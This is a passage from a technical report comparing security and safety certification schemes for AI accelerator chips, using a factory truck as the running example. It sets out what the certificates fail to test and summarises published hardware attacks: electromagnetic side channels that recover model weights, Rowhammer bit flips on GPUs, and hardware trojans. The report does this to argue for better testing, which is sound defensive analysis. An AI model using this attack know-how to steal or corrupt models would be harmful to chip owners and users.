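| AI Act, high-risk rules | EU | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | AI system in its intended use | Errors, faults, attacks on the model | Accuracy and robustness, without thresholds | Duties last for the system's life | New assessment after substantial changes |
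| T/CSAC 024-2025 | Cyber Security Association of China | Voluntary | Data-centre accelerator | Tampered firmware, known flaws; physical attacks optional | Model encryption, optional | No certificate | Chip must reject altered or older firmware |
| Anke | Two Chinese state bodies | Voluntary, but matters for state purchasing | Chip and its maker | Not clear from the level | Not clear from the level | 3 years | Unclear |

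### What the differences mean for the truck

Security and safety can conflict. When the enclave detects tampering, the best way to protect its keys is to shut the chip down, but the truck then loses its camera, possibly while it is moving. A security laboratory would check that the alarm goes off and the keys stay secret, but only a safety assessor would check that the truck also brakes.

The EUCC, PSA Certified and FIPS 140-3 cover components, while IEC 61508, the AI Act and TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue cover what the product does. If the truck meets ten people an hour and the model misses one person in 1,000, the model will miss someone about once every 100 hours. The hardware of a SIL 2 function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so the model's misses would be at least 10,000 times as frequent as dangerous hardware failures. A better chip would hardly reduce the danger,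 but a laser scanner that stops the truck without using AI could.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the US trusted-supplier programme assess organisations, while Anke assesses both the chip and its maker, and considers whether the maker can continue to supply the chip. Assessing the maker matters to a factory that expects to run its trucks for 15 years. An EUCC certificate is no evidence that the chip maker will still be in business in year ten, and the Cyber Resilience Act may require security fixes for only the first five years.

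Voluntary schemes have the most demanding attack tests, but the compulsory rules cover far more products, including those of companies that would never pay for an EUCC evaluation.

A truck may stand unattended in a yard overnight, where someone could unscrew the camera and take it, whereas a server sits in a locked data centre. A chip that is secure enough for a data centre may therefore not be secure enough for the truck, even though it is far more powerful.

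### Why the certificates do not add up

Suppose the enclave has an EUCC certificate, the root of trust has one from PSA Certified, the stopping function has one under IEC 61508, and the model has one from TÜV AUSTRIA. A salesperson might call the truck "certified safe and secure", although nobody has examined that claim.

One problem is that some parts fall between the certificates. As with the STM32N6, the device maker's own software has to check the weights in the flash memory. If it doesn't, an attacker can replace the model that TÜV AUSTRIA tested without affecting anything the EUCC or PSA certificate covers. The IEC 61508 assessor would examine this software, but mainly for errors that could keep the truck from braking.

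A change to the product also affects each certificate differently. If the chip maker repairs an exploitable flaw in the enclave's firmware, the new version needs another EUCC evaluation, and the safety assessor has to confirm that it doesn't delay braking. TÜV AUSTRIA's result still holds, because the weights are the same.

If the flaw is in the permanent boot code, the maker may be unable to fix it. The European Commission's rules then require withdrawal of the certificate, unless exploiting the flaw would take a stronger attacker than the certified level covers. The trucks would still be in use, and their safety certificate might remain valid.

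Within the EUCC, composite evaluation lets one laboratory build on another's results, and a certificate holder that finds a possible vulnerability must warn the holders of certificates that depend on its own. No similar arrangement connects an EUCC laboratory with an IEC 61508 assessor or with TÜV AUSTRIA. So the truck maker itself has to check that the versions match and that each certificate's assumptions hold in the truck.

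### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

Countries accept each other's security certificates mainly through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. It had 36 members when Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates and the others only accept them. The United Kingdom stopped issuing them in 2019 because its cyber security centre considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant to security, and because British demand was low.

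Members have to accept a certificate only up to EAL 2, plus requirements for fixing flaws. If the enclave is certified at EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5, the Canadian or Japanese authorities treat the certificate as EAL 2, which tests only against attackers with basic attack potential. The limit applies only to recognition between authorities, so a Canadian buyer can still read the full certification report and rely on it.

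Members recognise evaluation work up to a higher limit, EAL 4, when it uses a collaborative protection profile. An international group of experts writes each profile, and the arrangement's management committee endorses the group. One group published a profile for "dedicated security components" in 2020 and released drafts of version 2.0 for comment in 2024. If the enclave fits that profile, the chip maker could gain wider recognition, though still below AVA_VAN.5.

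### European certificates abroad and foreign ones in Europe

The EUCC lets private companies issue certificates, but this arrangement requires a government body to issue or supervise them. In March 2025 the arrangement's members agreed to keep recognising EUCC certificates from public bodies that already belong to it, such as the German security office. They agreed to recognise certificates from private bodies only if a government body licenses the certifier and the laboratory and checks each certificate.

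*302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from the Swedish government's certification office, CSEC, sets out the procedure in Sweden. The certification body sends CSEC its draft certificate and the laboratory's technical report. If CSEC finds problems, it refuses the arrangement's mark, but the EUCC certificate remains valid in the EU. The chip maker could therefore hold a certificate that Germany recognises but Japan does not.

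In the other direction, the EU has to conclude an agreement with a country before it treats that country's certificates as equal to its own. The country needs an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties, an independent accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. For certificates at the "high" level, it also needs public oversight equivalent to the EU's and a joint system of peer review.

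ENISA's *EUCC* states that mutual recognition "has not yet been established". EU countries that belong to the Common Criteria arrangement still accept certificates from its other members, including the United States, up to the arrangement's limit. But the chip maker could not use a US certificate in place of a third-party assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it is not a European certificate.

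### Agreements between consumer labels

Governments have found it easier to recognise each other's labels for consumer devices, where the requirements are simpler. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and, since 1 June 2026, Japan. The schemes' levels rarely match exactly. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, the German label counts as Singapore's Level 2 and South Korea's "Basic" certificate as Level 3. A product that complies with the UK's compulsory rules meets only Level 1.

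Even the lowest levels can differ. A product with Japan's first-level label needs extra evidence on one requirement to get Singapore's Level 1, and a home gateway needs extra evidence on five more, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

In October 2025 eleven governments, including those of Singapore, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada, launched the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative. The United States and China did not take part. The participants intend to consider common requirements, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025), so a label does not yet count in all eleven countries. The maker of a doorbell with the invented chip would benefit from these agreements, but the truck maker would not.

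### Recognition between China and the West

China does not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement. It is not among the 28 members listed in *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a page by the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF), or the eight countries that joined later. Chinese companies can still get certificates that members recognise, because recognition depends on which country issues the certificate, not on where the maker is based. The Common Criteria list of June 2024 includes Huawei database software certified in the Netherlands and Spain, and Huawei storage software certified in Spain.

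For AI chips, there is no public sign that any Western authority accepts an Anke level or that the Anke evaluators accept a Western certificate. Mutual recognition would be difficult because the schemes assess different things. An EUCC laboratory could confirm that the Ascend 950 protects its keys, but Anke evaluators also judge whether Huawei can keep supplying the chip, which the EUCC does not cover. Anke's level III also takes domestic production into account, so most foreign makers would probably fail it however secure their chips were.

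### The cost of selling in several markets

Figures on the cost of repeated certification are scarce. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore expects its agreements to save makers time and money, but gives no amounts. Applus+ Laboratories' *The EUCC Scheme* warns that companies may need separate US and EU Common Criteria certificates, though they can reuse much of the evaluation work. In the company's *EUCC QA, Challenges from a Expert Perspective*, Javier Tallón estimates that 80% of the work is the same. If a maker reused all of that work, getting both certificates would take about 1.2 times the effort of one evaluation, instead of twice. Applus+ sells evaluations, and the estimate is rough and applies to products in general.

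The saving is likely to be smaller between schemes that don't share a method. The chip maker might need an EUCC certificate for European customers, FIPS 140-3 for US agencies, and a Chinese cryptography certificate for buyers who apply the rules in T/CSAC 024-2025 to smaller chips. Three laboratories would test the same encryption engine, each under a different scheme's rules, and none of the certificates would cover the accelerator that detects people.

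## Gaps in hardware assurance: what the certificates do not test

The truck described in the last section could hold all its certificates even if its accelerator leaked the model, made calculation errors or ran a version of the network that no auditor had tested. Researchers have produced some of these failures on real chips, and operators of large data centres have reported others. Most of the evidence for the rest comes from proposals and simulations.

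### Model theft through side channels

Encrypting a model in storage does not protect it while the chip is computing with it. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) measured the electromagnetic emissions of two Nvidia modules for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, while these ran an image-recognition network. They assumed the attacker already knows the network's structure and can open the device and place a probe on the chip. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano.

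The network has millions of parameters, so this was less than 1% of them. Collecting and aligning the measurements on the Jetson Nano took up to 12 days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate a million weights would take more than 11 years, although a thief could divide the work among many computers. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access.

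Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered the structure of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, on a Coral development board. They identified the type, size and settings of the layers with 99.91% accuracy, in networks including the widely used ResNet-50. They needed physical access to the running chip and the ability to load their own models, and they removed the fan and heat sink. They recovered no weights, but they obtained the information that the *BarraCUDA* attack assumes the attacker already has. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, attack the same accelerator to recover its inputs, which in a medical device could be a patient's images.

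Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the matrix circuits that large models mostly use. With a probe on a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They also used an antenna to detect weight-dependent emissions, from a metre away and through glass, from an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. To narrow down one weight at that distance, they assumed they already knew the seven before it, and they do not yet consider the long-range attack practical.

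The strongest doubts come from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). Three of the team also worked on *BarraCUDA*. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements and counted how many the attacker needs to build a copy of a model that is as accurate as the original. For comparison, they also counted how many the attacker needs to recover a key of the encryption standard AES.

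| Target | Layers | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Qaiss and colleagues then added as much noise as they estimated was in the *BarraCUDA* measurements. With 12.24 million measurements of a trained network, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. They said the earlier experiment was easier because its network had random weights and because the attack used the correct values of the preceding weights at each step.

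This is better news for owners of large models than for makers of cameras and sensors. Qaiss and colleagues studied 16-bit floating-point models and left whole-number models for later work, noting that these may be easier to attack. Engineers usually compress models for small chips to 8-bit whole numbers. Part of a model may also be enough for a thief. In the same study, the recovered layers reduced the data needed to train an equivalent model and helped produce inputs that fooled the original. Many companies also adapt a public model by changing only a small share of its weights, so a thief would have to recover only that share.

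In a locked data centre, attackers can rarely place a probe on a chip. But *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) also describes attacks that need only software. For example, when several customers share a GPU, one customer's program can work out the structure of another's neural network from the delays when the GPU switches between their programs. The paper warns that new kinds of AI hardware reach the market before anyone fully understands how they leak information.

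Common Criteria has the best-developed method for this kind of testing, but it has no agreed attacks for compute cores. The side-channel test in China's T/CSAC 024-2025 does not cover compute cores either.

A laboratory could start with the standard leakage test that both Horvath papers use. It records the chip's emissions many times with a weight held constant and many times with the weight varying at random, and then compares the two groups at each moment of the calculation:

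*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is the average emission in each group, *s*² its variance and *n* the number of recordings. A value of *t* far from zero means that the emissions depend on the weight. The test needs fewer measurements than an attack, but it also finds leaks that nobody could exploit, so the laboratory would then need to attempt a theft and score the effort, as it does for smart cards. It should judge success by how well the stolen copy works, because a copied model can be useful with many wrong weights, whereas an attacker needs the whole cryptographic key.

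### Bit flips in accelerator memory

An attacker can also damage a model without physical access to the machine. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that repeatedly opens the same rows of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until bits flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with error correction switched off. Their program ran with ordinary user rights, and they assumed that the attacker shares the card with the victim, as some cloud services allow. They caused only eight bit flips, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image-recognition networks by between 56% and 80%.

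The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit flips and on the number format. In 16-bit floating point, five bits hold the exponent, and flipping the highest of them turns a weight of 0.42 into about 27,500. In the 8-bit format described at the start, the worst flip turned the same weight into −0.86. A single flip should therefore do less harm to a compressed model, although many flips could still ruin it.

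Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence. It corrects one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detects two, but three flips can make it alter the wrong bit. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is no longer enough. With error correction off, its attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, it caused about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer* had.

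With error correction on, their program caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error disables the card until someone resets it, which takes up to 20 minutes in a cloud service, so an attacker could keep the card out of use for up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also showed that a program with ordinary user rights can take control of the system despite error correction.

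All four cards are from one Nvidia generation and use GDDR6 memory, whereas the largest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory. *GPUHammer* explains that researchers lack open tools for testing newer versions of high-bandwidth memory, so their resistance to the attack is unknown. A company that rents a whole GPU and runs only programs it trusts faces much less risk than one that shares a GPU with strangers.

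OCP S.A.F.E. comes closest to covering Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, because at Scope 2 the reviewer considers attacks from one part of a device against another. Its companion list, S.O.L.I.D., calls for encrypted memory in accelerators, but encryption does not stop bits from flipping. Carmakers' coverage figures for error correction apply only to random faults. The published requirements of these schemes do not appear to include a Rowhammer test.

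A laboratory could run the published attack patterns for several days on several cards, with the settings customers receive, and report how often errors get past error correction. It would need to test more than one model, because the A5000 had about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4000. It would also have to repeat the tests when stronger patterns appear, since a card that did well in 2025 could have failed a year later with the same memory.

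### Silent data corruption

Arithmetic circuits can also produce wrong results without any attacker, and this silent data corruption has interrupted the training of large models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Meta's events made up 1.4% of its unexpected GPU interruptions.

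Six events in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs correspond to roughly 280 FIT (failures in a billion hours) per GPU. ISO 26262 allows less than 10 FIT for a whole ASIL D function. A car's chip is smaller and does different work, so its rate may be much lower. But Meta could count only the events it noticed, so the actual GPU rate may be higher.

Factory testing may miss some defective chips. *LLM-PRISM* notes that training pushes hardware to its limits and can activate hidden defects in chips that would probably pass the factory's stress tests.

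Engineers usually detect problems in training by watching a model's loss, a measure of its errors. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested how well this works by flipping bits in software while training two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which earlier words the model takes into account, barely changed the loss when they occurred but caused the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss that faded.

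Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps, so their experiment is better evidence of where faults do harm than of how often they do. They also propose a defence that calculates the queries and keys twice and monitors the other parts with less computation. On two somewhat larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the defence slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% and kept the results close to those of fault-free training.

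The failure-rate calculations in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 come closest to covering this gap. Data centres have no equivalent, since T/CSAC 024-2025 does not test an accelerator's arithmetic.

A laboratory could run calculations with known answers at different temperatures, voltages and loads. But most schemes certify a type of chip, and this kind of defect affects only some chips of that type. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. A certifier could achieve more by checking how well the maker screens every chip. The scheme could also require accelerators to repeat the calculations in service, as FIPS 140-3 requires for encryption engines.

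### Differences between the design and the chip

A review of the circuit code covers the design but not the manufactured chip. The factory could have added a hardware trojan, although known cases are scarce. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) cites earlier research in which attackers could quickly add a trojan directly to the files for the masks, the stencils that print the circuits, with little knowledge of the original design.

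The same work points out that a factory could use a second set of masks and alter only part of a batch. If 1% of the chips contain the trojan and a laboratory takes five apart, it has about a 5% chance of finding an altered chip. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy 299.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual visual inspection. The laboratory removes the package, polishes or etches away the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and compares the images with those of a chip known to be good. This destroys the inspected chip, and there may be no known good chip to compare it with if one factory makes all of them.

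Researchers have proposed ways around these problems:

- *EVHA* (2022) proposes a computer-vision system that searches electron-microscope images for circuit cells that someone has added, removed or changed. It would speed up the comparison.
- The 2022 trojan study uses deep learning on images of a chip's magnetic field, which do not require taking the chip apart. The researchers used reconfigurable chips as a stand-in for manufactured ones, so the method still has to prove itself on an accelerator.

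Designers can also build detection circuits into the chip, but the factory could alter those too. Self-tests that catch worn-out circuits may still miss sabotage. A chip often condenses its test results into a short signature, and a trojan can exploit the small chance that wrong results produce the correct signature.

Common Criteria comes closest to checking that manufactured chips match the one evaluated, through its site checks and, under the EUCC, the maker's promise that every unit will be identical to the one examined. The US trusted-supplier programme goes further, but only for military chips. A certification body could test the maker's promise by buying chips on the open market, so that the maker cannot choose the samples, and having a laboratory image them. An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so the laboratory could begin with the root of trust and the debug circuits,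 where a small change would do the most damage.

### The tested model and the deployed model

Even on a flawless chip, the model that runs may differ from the one the auditors tested. Compression changes almost every weight, and the compiler can change the results by reordering additions, even when the chip rounds each one correctly. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so a chip that starts with 8 and adds 0.003 twice rounds back to 8 each time. If the compiler reorders the sum so that the chip adds the two small numbers first, the result rounds to 8.0078.

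Two programs built from the same weights can also differ. *BarraCUDA* reports that TensorRT, the software that prepares networks for Nvidia's chips, times several implementations and uses the fastest, so the result could depend on the conditions during the build. An assessor cannot easily find out what the Edge TPU compiler did, because Google does not publish how the compiler works.

The size of a change to a network's weights is a poor guide to its effect. When Qaiss and colleagues changed a weight by the smallest possible step, rounding removed the difference within a few additions more than 80% of the time. They also built a copy of VGG-11 that had many wrong weights in one layer but matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%. In *GPUHammer*, however, one flipped bit made a network useless.

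Overall accuracy can also hide differences between the original model and the version on the chip. Suppose the original classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the chip's version 9,480. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the chip's version might get 50 images right that the original got wrong, and 70 wrong that the original got right. If all 70 are among the 500 images taken at night, and none of the 50 are, accuracy on the night images falls by 14 percentage points.

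No scheme described so far appears to require comparing the two versions. The AI Act's accuracy declaration comes closest to closing this gap, and TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical method would work on the finished device.

Comparing the original model with the version running on the device would be one of the cheapest tests to add, because the developer already has the test cases and nobody needs to open the chip. The assessor would run the same cases through both and report their accuracies and every disagreement, with separate figures for conditions such as darkness or rain.

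### AI tools that write or check chip designs

Engineers can use AI to write circuit code, choose which faults to simulate and, as *EVHA* proposes, examine microscope images. AI tools can introduce errors or weaknesses when writing code and miss them when checking it. If the same model does both, it may overlook its own mistakes. There is little public evidence about how often this happens in certified chips.

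The questions in ISO 26262 about how far a company can trust its tools are the most relevant here. Common Criteria instead requires the maker, from EAL 4 upwards, to use well-defined development tools whose documentation gives the meaning of every statement and option. Instructions to an AI model in ordinary English have no such fixed meaning, and the same instructions can produce different code on different days.

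A maker could reply that the AI model is doing an engineer's job, and that its output is ordinary circuit code in a well-defined language, which the laboratory can examine whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a fair answer as long as people or independent tools check the code. It is weaker if the company also relies on AI for the checking, or if AI produces code faster than the company's engineers can review it.

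An assessor could test a checking tool by planting known errors in a design. If the assessor plants 100 errors and the tool finds them all, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 3%. Real errors may be harder to find, especially if the tool was trained on examples similar to the planted errors. The assessor should therefore write new errors for the test and repeat it whenever the company changes the model behind the tool.

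The tools that reviewers use also need to be tested with planted flaws. Once OCP S.A.F.E. reviewers have to use AI, buyers would benefit from knowing how many of these flaws the reviewers' tools miss.

### Updates after certification

A certificate covers a particular version of a product, but attackers may find new ways to break it even if it doesn't change. Nvidia received a report of the *GPUThor* attack on 29 April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice. Until then, customers who followed Nvidia's advice to switch on error correction had no way of knowing that researchers had already defeated it.

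Such delays give the manufacturer time to prepare a response, and publishing earlier would also have informed attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty does not shorten these delays, because manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only if attackers are already exploiting it. A firmware update might make an attack harder, but it cannot replace the memory chips.

Models change more often than chips. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and wants to show each time that the error rate is below 1%. Under the fallback procedure from TÜV AUSTRIA's white paper, it could divide the 5% limit equally among the year's 12 versions. The first version would need 546 test cases without a mistake instead of 299. If every version passes, the requirement falls each month and reaches 299 in December, and the company uses about 4,600 fresh cases over the year. Fixed-sequence testing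 would take about 3,600, but it would have to stop at the first failure.

The schemes already partly address software changes. The EUCC and OCP S.A.F.E. have shorter procedures for some updates. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider describes them in advance and the first assessment covers them. None of these arrangements covers the firmware, the compiler and the model together, although a change to one can affect the others. For example, a new compiler could change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

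A laboratory and a manufacturer could agree on a set of short tests when they first certify a product. For each update, the laboratory would check that the chip still rejects altered firmware, calculates known answers correctly and recognises the agreed test images. It would carry out a full evaluation only if a test failed or the update changed a security function. This would take days instead of months, but would miss any new weakness the tests were not designed to find.

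### The cost of closing the gaps

Testing all of this on every accelerator would be slow and expensive. Evaluating even a small smart-card chip at the highest grade takes months of expert work. An accelerator is far larger, and laboratories would first have to develop methods for testing its compute cores, memory and links. By the time the evaluation finished, the manufacturer might be about to release the next generation. The cost could also favour the largest manufacturers, which can spread it over more chips.

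But a laboratory can check arithmetic, memory errors and the accuracy of the deployed model using only software. Trying to extract weights with a probe makes more sense for products that a thief can take away, such as the truck's camera. Taking chips apart to look for trojans is hard to justify for most commercial products, though a military buyer might consider it worth the cost.
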